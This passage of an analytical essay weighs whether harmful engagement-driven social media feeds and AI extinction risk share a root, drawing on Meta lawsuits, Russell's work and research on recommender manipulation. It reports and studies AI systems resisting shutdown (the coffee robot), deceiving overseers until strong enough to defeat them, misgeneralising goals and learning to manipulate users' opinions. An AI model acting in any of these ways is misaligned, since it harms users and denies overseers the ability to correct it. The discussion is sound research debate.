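Couldry's argument explains well why a company might press on after its own chief scientist has described the danger, but it explains much less about why the danger exists. A publicly owned laboratory with no shareholders would also struggle to supervise a model whose written reasoning no longer reliably showed what it was doing. It could still give a system an objective that left out something people need, like the oxygen in Russell's ocean example. Abolishing the profit motive might give its engineers more time, but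 they would still have to work out how to specify or learn what people want. OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to count against Couldry's argument, because the company appears to have put safety ahead of a product launch. He acknowledges the decision but doubts that companies will do the same when more money is at stake.

A third essay from 2026, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, argues for treating the two kinds of problem separately. It recommends making technology companies pay their own energy and environmental costs, taxing and redistributing their profits, and enforcing antitrust law. It presents these measures as responses to problems with capitalism that AI makes worse, and says they would be needed in any case. On this view, a reformer can support all of them and still leave the technical problem to engineers.

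### How to tell a mistake from a choice

The dispute over feeds is partly factual, because what a company does after it discovers a harm is evidence of why the harm continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can rank its feed with formula X or formula Y.

| | Yearly profit | Effect on users' wellbeing | Profit if the company pays 0.2 for each point of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula X | 100 | −30 | 94 |
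| Formula Y | 96 | +10 | 96 |

Russell's diagnosis fits a company that has never measured wellbeing. It will choose X because its objective leaves wellbeing out and nobody has noticed. Once the managers see the wellbeing figures in the third column, they will switch to Y if they care about their users, or if they expect unhappy users to leave and take more than 4 units of profit with them. If they care only about profit and expect users to stay, they will keep X, knowing that it harms users. A tax, fine or lawsuit that costs them more than about 0.13 for each point of harm would change their minds. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost that the person who causes it doesn't pay.

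The best-known real case is Facebook's decision in January 2018 to rank its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and the media, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the company measured success in points, with one for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. The documents also showed that staff had worried about a fall in comments and other interactions during 2017, so the company had a business reason for the change as well as the one it gave publicly.

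According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers later found that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now did better. Staff proposed removing the extra weight given to posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and Facebook did this for posts on civic and health topics. After a 2020 meeting with Zuckerberg, an employee reported that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Facebook responded that any ranking system can end up promoting harmful posts, and that it had teams working to find and reduce them.

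Both diagnoses fit part of this history. The 2018 formula looks like a case of misspecification. Executives chose a goal that users might well value, measured it by counting comments and reactions, and got more anger. The incentive argument better explains what happened after the researchers reported back, because the company then knew what the formula was doing and kept most of it. Yet the reported reason for refusing the wider fix was a loss of interactions, the company's own proxy, and the note did not mention revenue. Managers may have been protecting profit, or they may have come to treat their metric as the goal. The partial fix also counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a company never gives up engagement for anything.

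### Allegations, findings and terms in the 2026 cases against Meta

The Journal's 2021 reports also said that Facebook, now called Meta, knew that Instagram could harm teenagers. A group of state attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states claimed that Meta designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled families about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. The first two claims are a legal version of the incentive argument.

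Four of the states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, told the court Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety. He said it had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this damaged their mental wellbeing, and that it earns nothing from people who put its products down. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety and privacy in his testimony.

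The two sides settled the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that Zuckerberg never took the stand, the jury gave no verdict, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The jury therefore never weighed Béjar's account, which remains the sworn testimony of one former insider.

New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding what it had learnt about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury sided with the state and found thousands of violations, with penalties totaling $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict. The jury's decision is the best legal support so far for the critics'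 claim that the company knew about the harm, but it doesn't show how much of that harm came from the ranking of posts rather than from messages from strangers, notifications or the amount of time children spent online.

The Oakland settlement is a contract, so it shows what Meta was willing to accept. Among the main terms that the California Attorney General lists are these:

- a daily limit of two hours for users under 18, which only a parent can lift
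- a block on use between midnight and 6am, on the same condition
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes to users under 18
- the option of a feed without personalised recommendations
- an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states

The judge approved the deal after questioning the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

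These terms restrict how long a teenager can use the feed, when, and with which features. None of them changes what the personalised feed maximises while the teenager is using it. The closest is the option to switch personalisation off, which Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, described to Jackson as "a major missed opportunity". Few people change their default settings, and the alternative is a chronological feed, which users tend to dislike. She would have preferred to let people build their own recommendations from subjects and accounts they choose. That would change the objective in a way Russell might also welcome.

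The states put the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, and Meta puts it at about $18 billion, of which only about $12.7 billion is unconditional. The unconditional part averages roughly $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Jackson puts the cost of the whole settlement at about three months' profit. A fairer comparison would be with what Meta earns from American teenagers alone, and the time limits may cost the company more than the payments do. Still, a sum this size may not be enough to make Meta prefer a different formula. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, told Jackson that settling was itself "a business decision", because it kept more damaging evidence from coming out.

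In its announcement, Meta (2026) called a safe and productive experience for teenagers "an absolute imperative". It pointed to its Teen Accounts, launched in 2024, which apply protections automatically. It also argued that limits on one app do little good because teenagers "simply move to another". The states can therefore collect all of the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. If those companies do, Meta's daily limit drops from two hours to one.

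Meta gains from this argument, since it would like its rivals to carry the same burdens, but it's also a good argument about incentives. A company that makes its product less absorbing will lose young users to companies that don't, so even well-meaning managers have a reason to wait for everyone else to act. Critics of business incentives have been making the same point about the whole industry.

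Florida's attorney general stayed out of the settlement because he thought the terms were not tough enough. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, and says more must be done about the data practices that drive these harms.

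### Russell on by-products and corporations

Russell accepts a large part of this. When the World Economic Forum podcast's host asked him whether anyone had built polarisation into the algorithms, he said he thought it was a by-product and that he was willing to give the platforms "some benefit of the doubt". He added that when an algorithm earns a lot of money, there is a lot of pressure not to change it, and that the company earning that money protects the algorithm, consciously or not. He also blamed an outside industry of clickbait and disinformation, which he said has learnt to exploit the way feeds change people and uses it to create whatever polarisation suits its purposes.

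Rosenstein's history of the like button has the same two stages. An engineer builds something with good intentions, it turns out to have harmful but profitable effects, and the company keeps it. The 2018 change at Facebook went much the same way. So Russell and his critics agree more than their vocabulary suggests about how a harmful feed arises and why it lasts, but they disagree about which stage to call the root.

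Russell has also applied his diagnosis to companies. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a socialist website's summary of his BBC talks, reports his remark that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms". According to the summary, he saw no point in blaming them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and he wanted the rules changed. Just as a feed maximises engagement without accounting for the user's wellbeing, the company that owns it maximises profit without accounting for anything that costs it nothing. In both cases a powerful system pursues an incomplete objective, and the remedy is to correct the objective from outside.

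This brings the two views together, and Rosenstein's idea of corporate reward hacking is nearly the same. But it somewhat weakens the shared-root claim. If corporations are misaligned in the same sense as feeds, then so were the makers of polluting factories, and the root is much older than AI. A diagnosis this broad gives no special reason to look to computer scientists for the cure. Russell's case for fearing very capable machines then has to rest more on what sets them apart, mainly their ability to resist correction.

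The critics would also ask who "we" are. Midas went hungry because of his own wish, but the teenagers who use Instagram didn't write company law or the rules on advertising, and Rosenstein complains that corporations buy the politicians who do. Blame also applies differently to a corporation than to Russell's machine, which has no reason to care about anything missing from its objective. A corporation consists of people who can read an internal report, understand that their product is hurting someone and decide what to do. Once they have read it, "by-product" no longer fully describes the harm that follows. Russell concedes more of this point than he disputes, because his own account of how revenue protects the algorithm explains why a company might not use a better design.

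According to the summary *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, Russell said in the last lecture that businesses would have a strong financial reason to follow his principles, since a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. He added that they also have a reason to be first to market, so codes of conduct would be necessary. Meta's settlement suggests that the incentive to avoid disaster works slowly. The payouts came five years after newspapers reported what the company knew, and it kept running the product in the meantime.

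## The case that harmful feeds and extinction are different problems

Couldry and Russell both trace harmful feeds and the danger of extinction to the same cause. Other critics accept that feeds do harm but deny that this reveals much about extinction. Some doubt that AI will ever wipe out humanity. But people who do fear extinction can also object, if they expect it to result from a flaw that feeds don't have.

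### The premises that a feed doesn't supply

Arguments that AI could cause extinction usually begin, like Russell's account of feeds, with a badly stated goal. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the steps that follow in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They take Russell's point that a machine with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, and add that it may become far more intelligent than people, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself. It could then outwit anyone who tried to correct its goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down reasoning about AI risk, finds a similar argument among 12 speakers. Their version also depends on the claim that most possible goals leave no place for humans.

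Getting from a harmful feed to extinction therefore takes at least four more premises.

| Extra premise | What the feared machine would have | What a feed has |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Skill at almost any task | Predictions of users' reactions and a rule for sorting posts |
| Planning and acting in the physical world | Long plans, carried out through computers, money, people or robots | One kind of action, choosing and ordering posts |
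| Resistance to correction | A reason to stop people changing its goal, and the means to do so | No means of stopping engineers who rewrite the formula |
| Irreversible harm | Control that people can never regain | Damage that leaves society able to respond |

The second premise concerns the actions a system can take, which are separate from its intelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) call the range of actions open to a system its "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. A feed has very few, and it affects the physical world only through what its users do after reading. An AI agent with internet access has many more. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

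Russell supports the third premise with a short mathematical argument, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes from an online debate. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell said that the best plan must include pressing the button. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 5%. The robot can expect 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, even though it has no survival instinct. The result assumes that pressing the button uses up almost none of the reward. If reaching the button used up a tenth of the reward, the robot could expect only 0.90 and would do better to leave the person alone.

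The fourth premise separates extinction from even very serious product failures. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear superintelligence generally believe that switching one on before solving alignment would permanently end any chance of controlling it or changing its goals. Some of the harm that critics attribute to feeds is permanent for the people who suffer it, but Meta's users, a New Mexico jury and 29 state governments could still demand changes.

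### Feeds as an ordinary product failure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the extra premises will all hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, a powerful technology that people adopt gradually and can control by familiar means. Companies can audit and monitor AI systems, build in circuit breakers that halt them when they cross a limit, and give each system only the access its task requires. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

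"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. The risk of an asteroid strike can be speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave one asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and better measurements later resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative, because more observation probably won't reveal whether a war will happen.

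They doubt the catastrophe mainly because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

Social media is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and they discuss it. They think the market has mostly rewarded safety in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. On social media, however, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the difference by saying that it is much easier to blame a car for a crash than a feed for a social problem, and that societies have had a century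 to develop standards for transport. They recommend gathering evidence early and making companies more open, neither of which requires a theory of superintelligence.

They also explain the harm differently. Russell derives it from the formula, whereas they count social media among the technologies whose effects emerge from complex interactions with people, effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

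Feeds weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about early tests. Their paperclip robot fails on its first trip to the store because it steals. A feed with an incomplete objective can pass every test its owners care about if those tests measure engagement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some future uses of AI will resemble social media more than transport. They must therefore assume that a machine seeking power would be as easy to catch as the thieving robot, which would not be true if the machine hid what it was doing.

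They consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view, since tests found the deception before release. But Pachocki has warned that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, which suggests that detection may not keep up.

Their optimism about control also rests partly on a prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount some existing tests because the people in them had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one, the AI tried to get people to donate their £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. If the prediction is wrong, control becomes harder, because a machine might talk its overseers out of stopping it. The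 AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, rejects both the claim that control is enough without alignment and the policy of giving speculative risks a low priority.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They accept that AI which manipulates people could damage democracy and society, and say these risks "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". In the past, one species has driven another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI can do none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligent machine would therefore have reason to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants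 that produce their oxygen. Full automation of mining, shipping, power and chip-making would remove that dependence, but the path there is long, and people could stop at each major step.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that the timing of these opportunities matters. People can decide not to build a superintelligent machine, but once it exists, it may get what it needs by trading on financial markets or manipulating people, so its dependence on people offers much less protection. Opportunities to stop also help only if people take them. Facebook's researchers told the company that its 2018 ranking formula rewarded outrage, but it made only part of the change they proposed.

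LeCun's shorter answer to the coffee robot, reported by The Next Web (2019), was that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding to the objective later. LeCun worked at Facebook, where engineers could change the feed's objective, but the company did not have enough reason to do so.

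The safety researcher David Krueger argues from this sort of conduct that companies will provide too little protection from extinction, because such protection is a common good. He cites the condemnation of Facebook over its role in the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, and the criticism of Instagram's effects on teenage girls. If he is right, feeds are relevant to extinction as evidence of how companies behave, regardless of what was wrong with the formula.

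Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulating companies that neglect safety, which they say ended similar problems in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Those industries had many accidents to learn from. Whether regulation would work for very capable AI depends on the fourth premise, because nobody can regulate after an accident that ends human control.

### A bad goal from a good objective

Someone can accept all four extra premises and still think that feeds are the wrong example. A feed's formula leaves things out, and anyone who can read it can find what is missing. But a more capable system might learn a bad goal even though its designers rewarded exactly the right thing, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

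In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the phenomenon with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each round, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles while losing points, even though it could observe the losses. In training, following the bot had earned the same points as working out the right order, so the rewards did not favour either goal.

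When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. An agent that does nothing usually scores around zero, but the one that followed the misleading bot scored far below zero. Greater ability makes the second kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if a planning system has learned the wrong goal, understanding the world better may only help it reach that goal.

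The fix is different too. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained for only 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained for 100 steps had also spent time without monsters, and they switched to apples. More varied training solved the problem without changing the reward.

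Deception would make the fault harder to find. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with goals its overseers would reject has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to defeat them. Its good record would be poor evidence of its goals. When X publishes its ranking weights, outsiders can see what the feed is optimized for, but reading the sphere agent's reward would have given them the wrong idea of what it had learned to do.

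This is a serious objection to the shared-root claim, because it means extinction could happen without a misspecified objective. Russell already allows something close to it when he says that chatbots may pick up goals by imitating people. He could widen the claim to say that feeds and dangerous machines both competently pursue things people don't want. The wider claim may well be true, but it would no longer imply that the objective is what needs repair. Goal misgeneralisation could also affect Russell's remedy. Engineers might reward a machine for deferring to people and end up with one that defers only in situations like those in training.

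### How much one example can prove

Defenders of the claim that the two problems share a root can reply that they need feeds only as evidence that companies build machines with incomplete objectives and keep using them, not as proof of the whole argument.

Suppose a sceptic sees a 50% chance that companies will build a very capable machine with a seriously incomplete objective, and a 10% chance that such a machine would cause extinction. These invented figures give a total risk of 5%. Learning about the history of feeds might raise the first figure to 90%, and the total to 9%. But this evidence could never raise the total above 10%, because it doesn't change the second figure. To go higher, the sceptic would need evidence about the extra premises, which a machine that only sorts posts can't provide.

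This reply works if people who use the example don't claim more than it shows. In his Senate testimony, Russell moves so quickly from recommender systems to deceptive machines that a listener could easily take the first as evidence of the second.

### Present harms that make later dangers worse

Feeds could also contribute to extinction, even if they fail in a different way from the machine people fear. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be one itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could push countries to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

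In their account, recommenders that maximise engagement favour angry and emotional posts, which increases polarisation and helps misinformation spread. Polarised voters elect politicians who won't compromise, so legislatures struggle to pass laws against serious dangers. Misinformation also reduces trust in public institutions, so fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines in a pandemic. Similar distrust makes it harder to agree on a response to climate change.

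A small loss of trust in government could greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that would end civilisation if nobody contained it, and that a well-trusted government would contain it nine times out of ten. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If distrust reduces the success rate to eight in ten, the risk doubles to 0.2%, even though feeds don't kill anyone directly. These numbers are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the link as a hypothesis.

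Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a broader distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI assistants built into recommender systems manipulate people continuously, fake material has ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, people no longer believe official information, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system in the story has the goal of destroying humanity or the power to do it.

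One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19. The scenario is more convincing as a route to a long and terrible decline than to extinction. Kasirzadeh's definition of existential risk includes any decline from which humanity can't recover, so it is broader than the extinction Russell warns about. Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about gradual damage to society, but they think it unlikely to be existential.

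A causal link of this kind gives the shared-root claim little support. A feed that its owners designed to enrage people would weaken society just as much as one with a badly chosen formula, so the link doesn't require the objective to be a mistake. It does require feeds to polarise or misinform people on a large scale, which Russell's argument about extinction doesn't assume. If feeds don't have these effects, they can't lead to catastrophe in this way, however incomplete their objectives are.

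## Can a feed learn to change its users? Theory and simulation

Russell's most specific claim about social media is that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will learn to push its users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views are easier to predict. Pushing users this way raises the algorithm's score only if later clicks count towards it.

### When it pays to change someone

Suppose a feed repeatedly shows a user one of two items, A or X. Users click A half the time. At first they click X only 30% of the time, but each showing of X has a 10% chance of permanently raising the user's click rate for X to 90%. The table compares a feed that always shows A with one that always shows X.

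| Items shown | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always item X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 84 |

The last column gives the expected total clicks over *n* showings, 0.9*n* − 6(1 − 0.9ⁿ), where 0.9ⁿ is the chance that a user is still unchanged after them. The users and items are the same in every row, so whether changing users yields more clicks depends only on the horizon.

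A more sophisticated feed could monitor for signs that the user has changed. Showing item X to an unchanged user immediately loses 0.2 clicks, but has a 10% chance of adding 0.4 clicks to every later item, an average gain of 0.04 clicks per item. Showing X therefore increases the expected total number of clicks when more than five items follow.

The changed user in this example is more predictable, since a 90% chance of a click is less uncertain than a 50% chance. But this helps the feed only because the user also clicks more. A user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable and does not help the feed. Russell's argument therefore holds only if extreme users click more often, as well as more predictably.

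### Three studies of simulated users

Researchers have tested whether learning algorithms find strategies like this one. All three studies described here used simulated users, and the researchers decided beforehand how recommendations would change them. The results show whether an algorithm will exploit an opportunity to change users, but not how often such opportunities arise with real people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that an incentive to change users can exist without affecting what an algorithm does. The incentive exists if changing users would raise the algorithm's score, but it can stay hidden if training never connects the algorithm's choices with their later effects, as when only the next click counts.

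Their simplest tests involve no users. In one, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting adds half a point in the current round and takes a full point off the next, so constant defection scores −0.5 a round and constant cooperation scores 0. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current round, which should make it defect, and without further changes, it did. Then they added an outer loop that trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, cooperation became common. Each copy still learned from the current round alone, but the loop favoured copies whose earlier choices had left them in a good position.

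One learning method failed even without the loop. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because its current choice usually matched its previous one, it credited current cooperation with points earned by cooperating in the previous round. An algorithm set to ignore the future may therefore still behave as if it took the future into account.

The team then built a toy news site. Showing a story always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting which story a reader would click, so predictable readers directly raised its score. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed their readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

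Recommenders without the loop also changed their readers, because the researchers had built that drift into the site. The loop increased the drift, but only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. A fix that moved the copies between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier effects, worked in the abstract tests but failed on the news site.

Companies run something like an outer loop when they tune a feed's weights to raise retention, as Thorburn and colleagues say some do, or when they test several versions and keep the one that brings the most people back. The comparison is only suggestive, because the loop in the experiment made many automatic selections, and a few product tests a year may select far too weakly to matter.

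Long-horizon feeds usually rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) traces the causal routes from a recommendation to a later reward. On the route designers intend, the system shows something the user likes and the user clicks. Another route runs through the user's opinions, which the system can't observe but can alter. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a system's learning to use this second route.

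Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing of the five users starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking anything else. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click their own side's, up to a limit of 75%. This greatly simplifies an effect that other researchers had reported among real social media users. It also differs from the familiar story, in which a feed radicalises people by showing them more of what they already believe.

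The algorithm learned to use the effect. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their opinions, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. Showing the most left-wing user seven right-wing articles would lose about two clicks, but if this raised the chance of a click on left-wing articles all the way to 75%, the last 15 recommendations would gain about five. The centrist user's opinions couldn't be changed, and the algorithm just recommended centrist articles to that user. This is good evidence that it was exploiting the effect on opinions, since an algorithm that merely favoured partisan articles would have shown them to the centrist too.

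A much cruder strategy earned about as much reward. It showed random articles for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the polarising strategy when a safer one would have worked about as well. But it also means that polarising users added little reward, even in a simulation designed to allow it. The comparison is slightly flawed, since some of the random articles would also have polarised users.

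*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, comes closest to his argument. It represents a person's tastes as a direction on a circle. The simulated users all start near 130 degrees. The researchers made them choose less randomly if their tastes are near 80 degrees or, especially, near 270, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The users also drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

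Engagement alone can't show whether a recommender has served its users or changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare how each user's preferences change against "safe shifts", changes they are fairly willing to trust. They consider two candidates, no change at all and whatever change a random feed would have produced. They then ask how much the items the user chose would have appealed to that user if their preferences had followed each safe shift instead.

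| How the user's choices score | Short-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, from items that would have had slightly negative value to users as they were at the start. The short-horizon recommender changed users in the same direction, but by less.

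The penalised version was trained on all three measures together, so its high scores in the lower rows are partly to be expected. It also lost about 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree, particularly as the penalised system had lower engagement than the short-horizon one.

Carroll and colleagues also tried to predict such changes before a recommender goes live, using records of past choices. Their predictive model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon system's score by users' original tastes, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. With real users, nobody would know the true figure. They also say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will be like that.

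### Are real people too hard to change?

One practical objection to Russell's claim is that real people may be much harder to change than simulated ones. Any gain from making them more predictable could be too small to detect amid the noise in their behaviour. An algorithm could probably gain far more by getting better at serving people's existing tastes.

The two-item example shows how strong this objection can be. If each showing of item X has a 0.1% chance of changing the user instead of 10%, the feed gains from showing X only when more than 500 items remain, so a feed with a horizon of 100 items would do better to show A.

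Noise is less of an obstacle for a big platform. Suppose the chance is 1%, and the feed shows item X once, at the start of 100 items. The expected gain is 0.2 clicks, while luck typically moves one user's total by about five clicks in either direction. A few hundred users would be too few to detect that gain. It would begin to stand out with about 7,000 users in each of two groups, and large platforms experiment on millions. A learning system still has to try the strategy often enough, and to connect a click with something it showed the user much earlier.

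Some apparent changes in taste only reveal preferences that users already had. If a feed recommends a cookery channel a woman had never heard of, she may watch its next ten videos. This gives the feed a long-run incentive to recommend the channel, but she may have liked that kind of cooking all along.

Others doubt that predictability explains why algorithms recommend extreme content. In an online discussion of a video called *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant guessed that training would produce an algorithm that recommended extreme political videos even if they didn't make people's views more predictable, because such videos get clicks straight away. Another argued that it doesn't matter whether an algorithm "intends" to radicalise anyone, since training selects whatever scores best.

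Kasirzadeh and Evans give a formal version of the same test. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two recommendations never differ, any change in its users is a side effect.

In the two-item example, a feed with a 100-item horizon shows item X, but it would show item A if item X never changed anybody. It therefore has an incentive to change people and acts on it. If users instead clicked item X 60% of the time from the start, even a feed that counts only the next click would show it and change just as many people. That feed would still show item X if the item changed nobody, so the change is a side effect.

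Shortening the horizon would fix the first feed but not the second. Either feed could support the basic claim that social media harms and extinction risk share a root, because neither objective accounts for what happens to the user's tastes. But Russell says that algorithms have *learned to manipulate* people, which requires an incentive to change them. The closest parallel with a dangerous machine also requires that incentive, because such a machine would act on people as a means of reaching its goal.

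A platform's owner could deliberately try to change users' opinions. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage such changes, but stated that the work was not meant to prove that this is happening now.

### Do companies run feeds that look ahead?

*Horizon* (2018), a Facebook paper, describes a system that decides whether to send or drop each notification to a user's phone. An earlier version predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions" and combined them in a weighted score. The new version used reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of sending and of dropping each notification. It received rewards for the user's activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sent. Activity and meaningful interactions rose significantly.

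This shows that Facebook was taking later effects into account by 2018, but not that doing so caused the improvement. Facebook compared the new system with the old prediction model, not with a reinforcement learner that counted only the next response. The new system also retrained every day on data from its own decisions, which improved its results. Because it could only send or drop each notification, it might have led people to check their phones more often, but it couldn't choose a series of political posts.

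*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning is rarely used outside the laboratory in fields such as recommendation and pricing, and that few of these uses are adequately documented. One of its main cases is a 2019 YouTube system, one of several that proposed videos for a separate model to rank. It counted rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. A change to how the system chose a whole set of videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%, but YouTube's researchers never tested whether counting later rewards had helped.

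*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, that tries to shorten the time until people open the app again. The system counts many future visits, weighting each one 5% less than the one before, so a return 14 visits from now still counts about half as much as the next. In a simulator built from user records, a simplified version that counted later visits brought 60.1% of users back the next day, compared with 59.6% for one that counted only the current visit.

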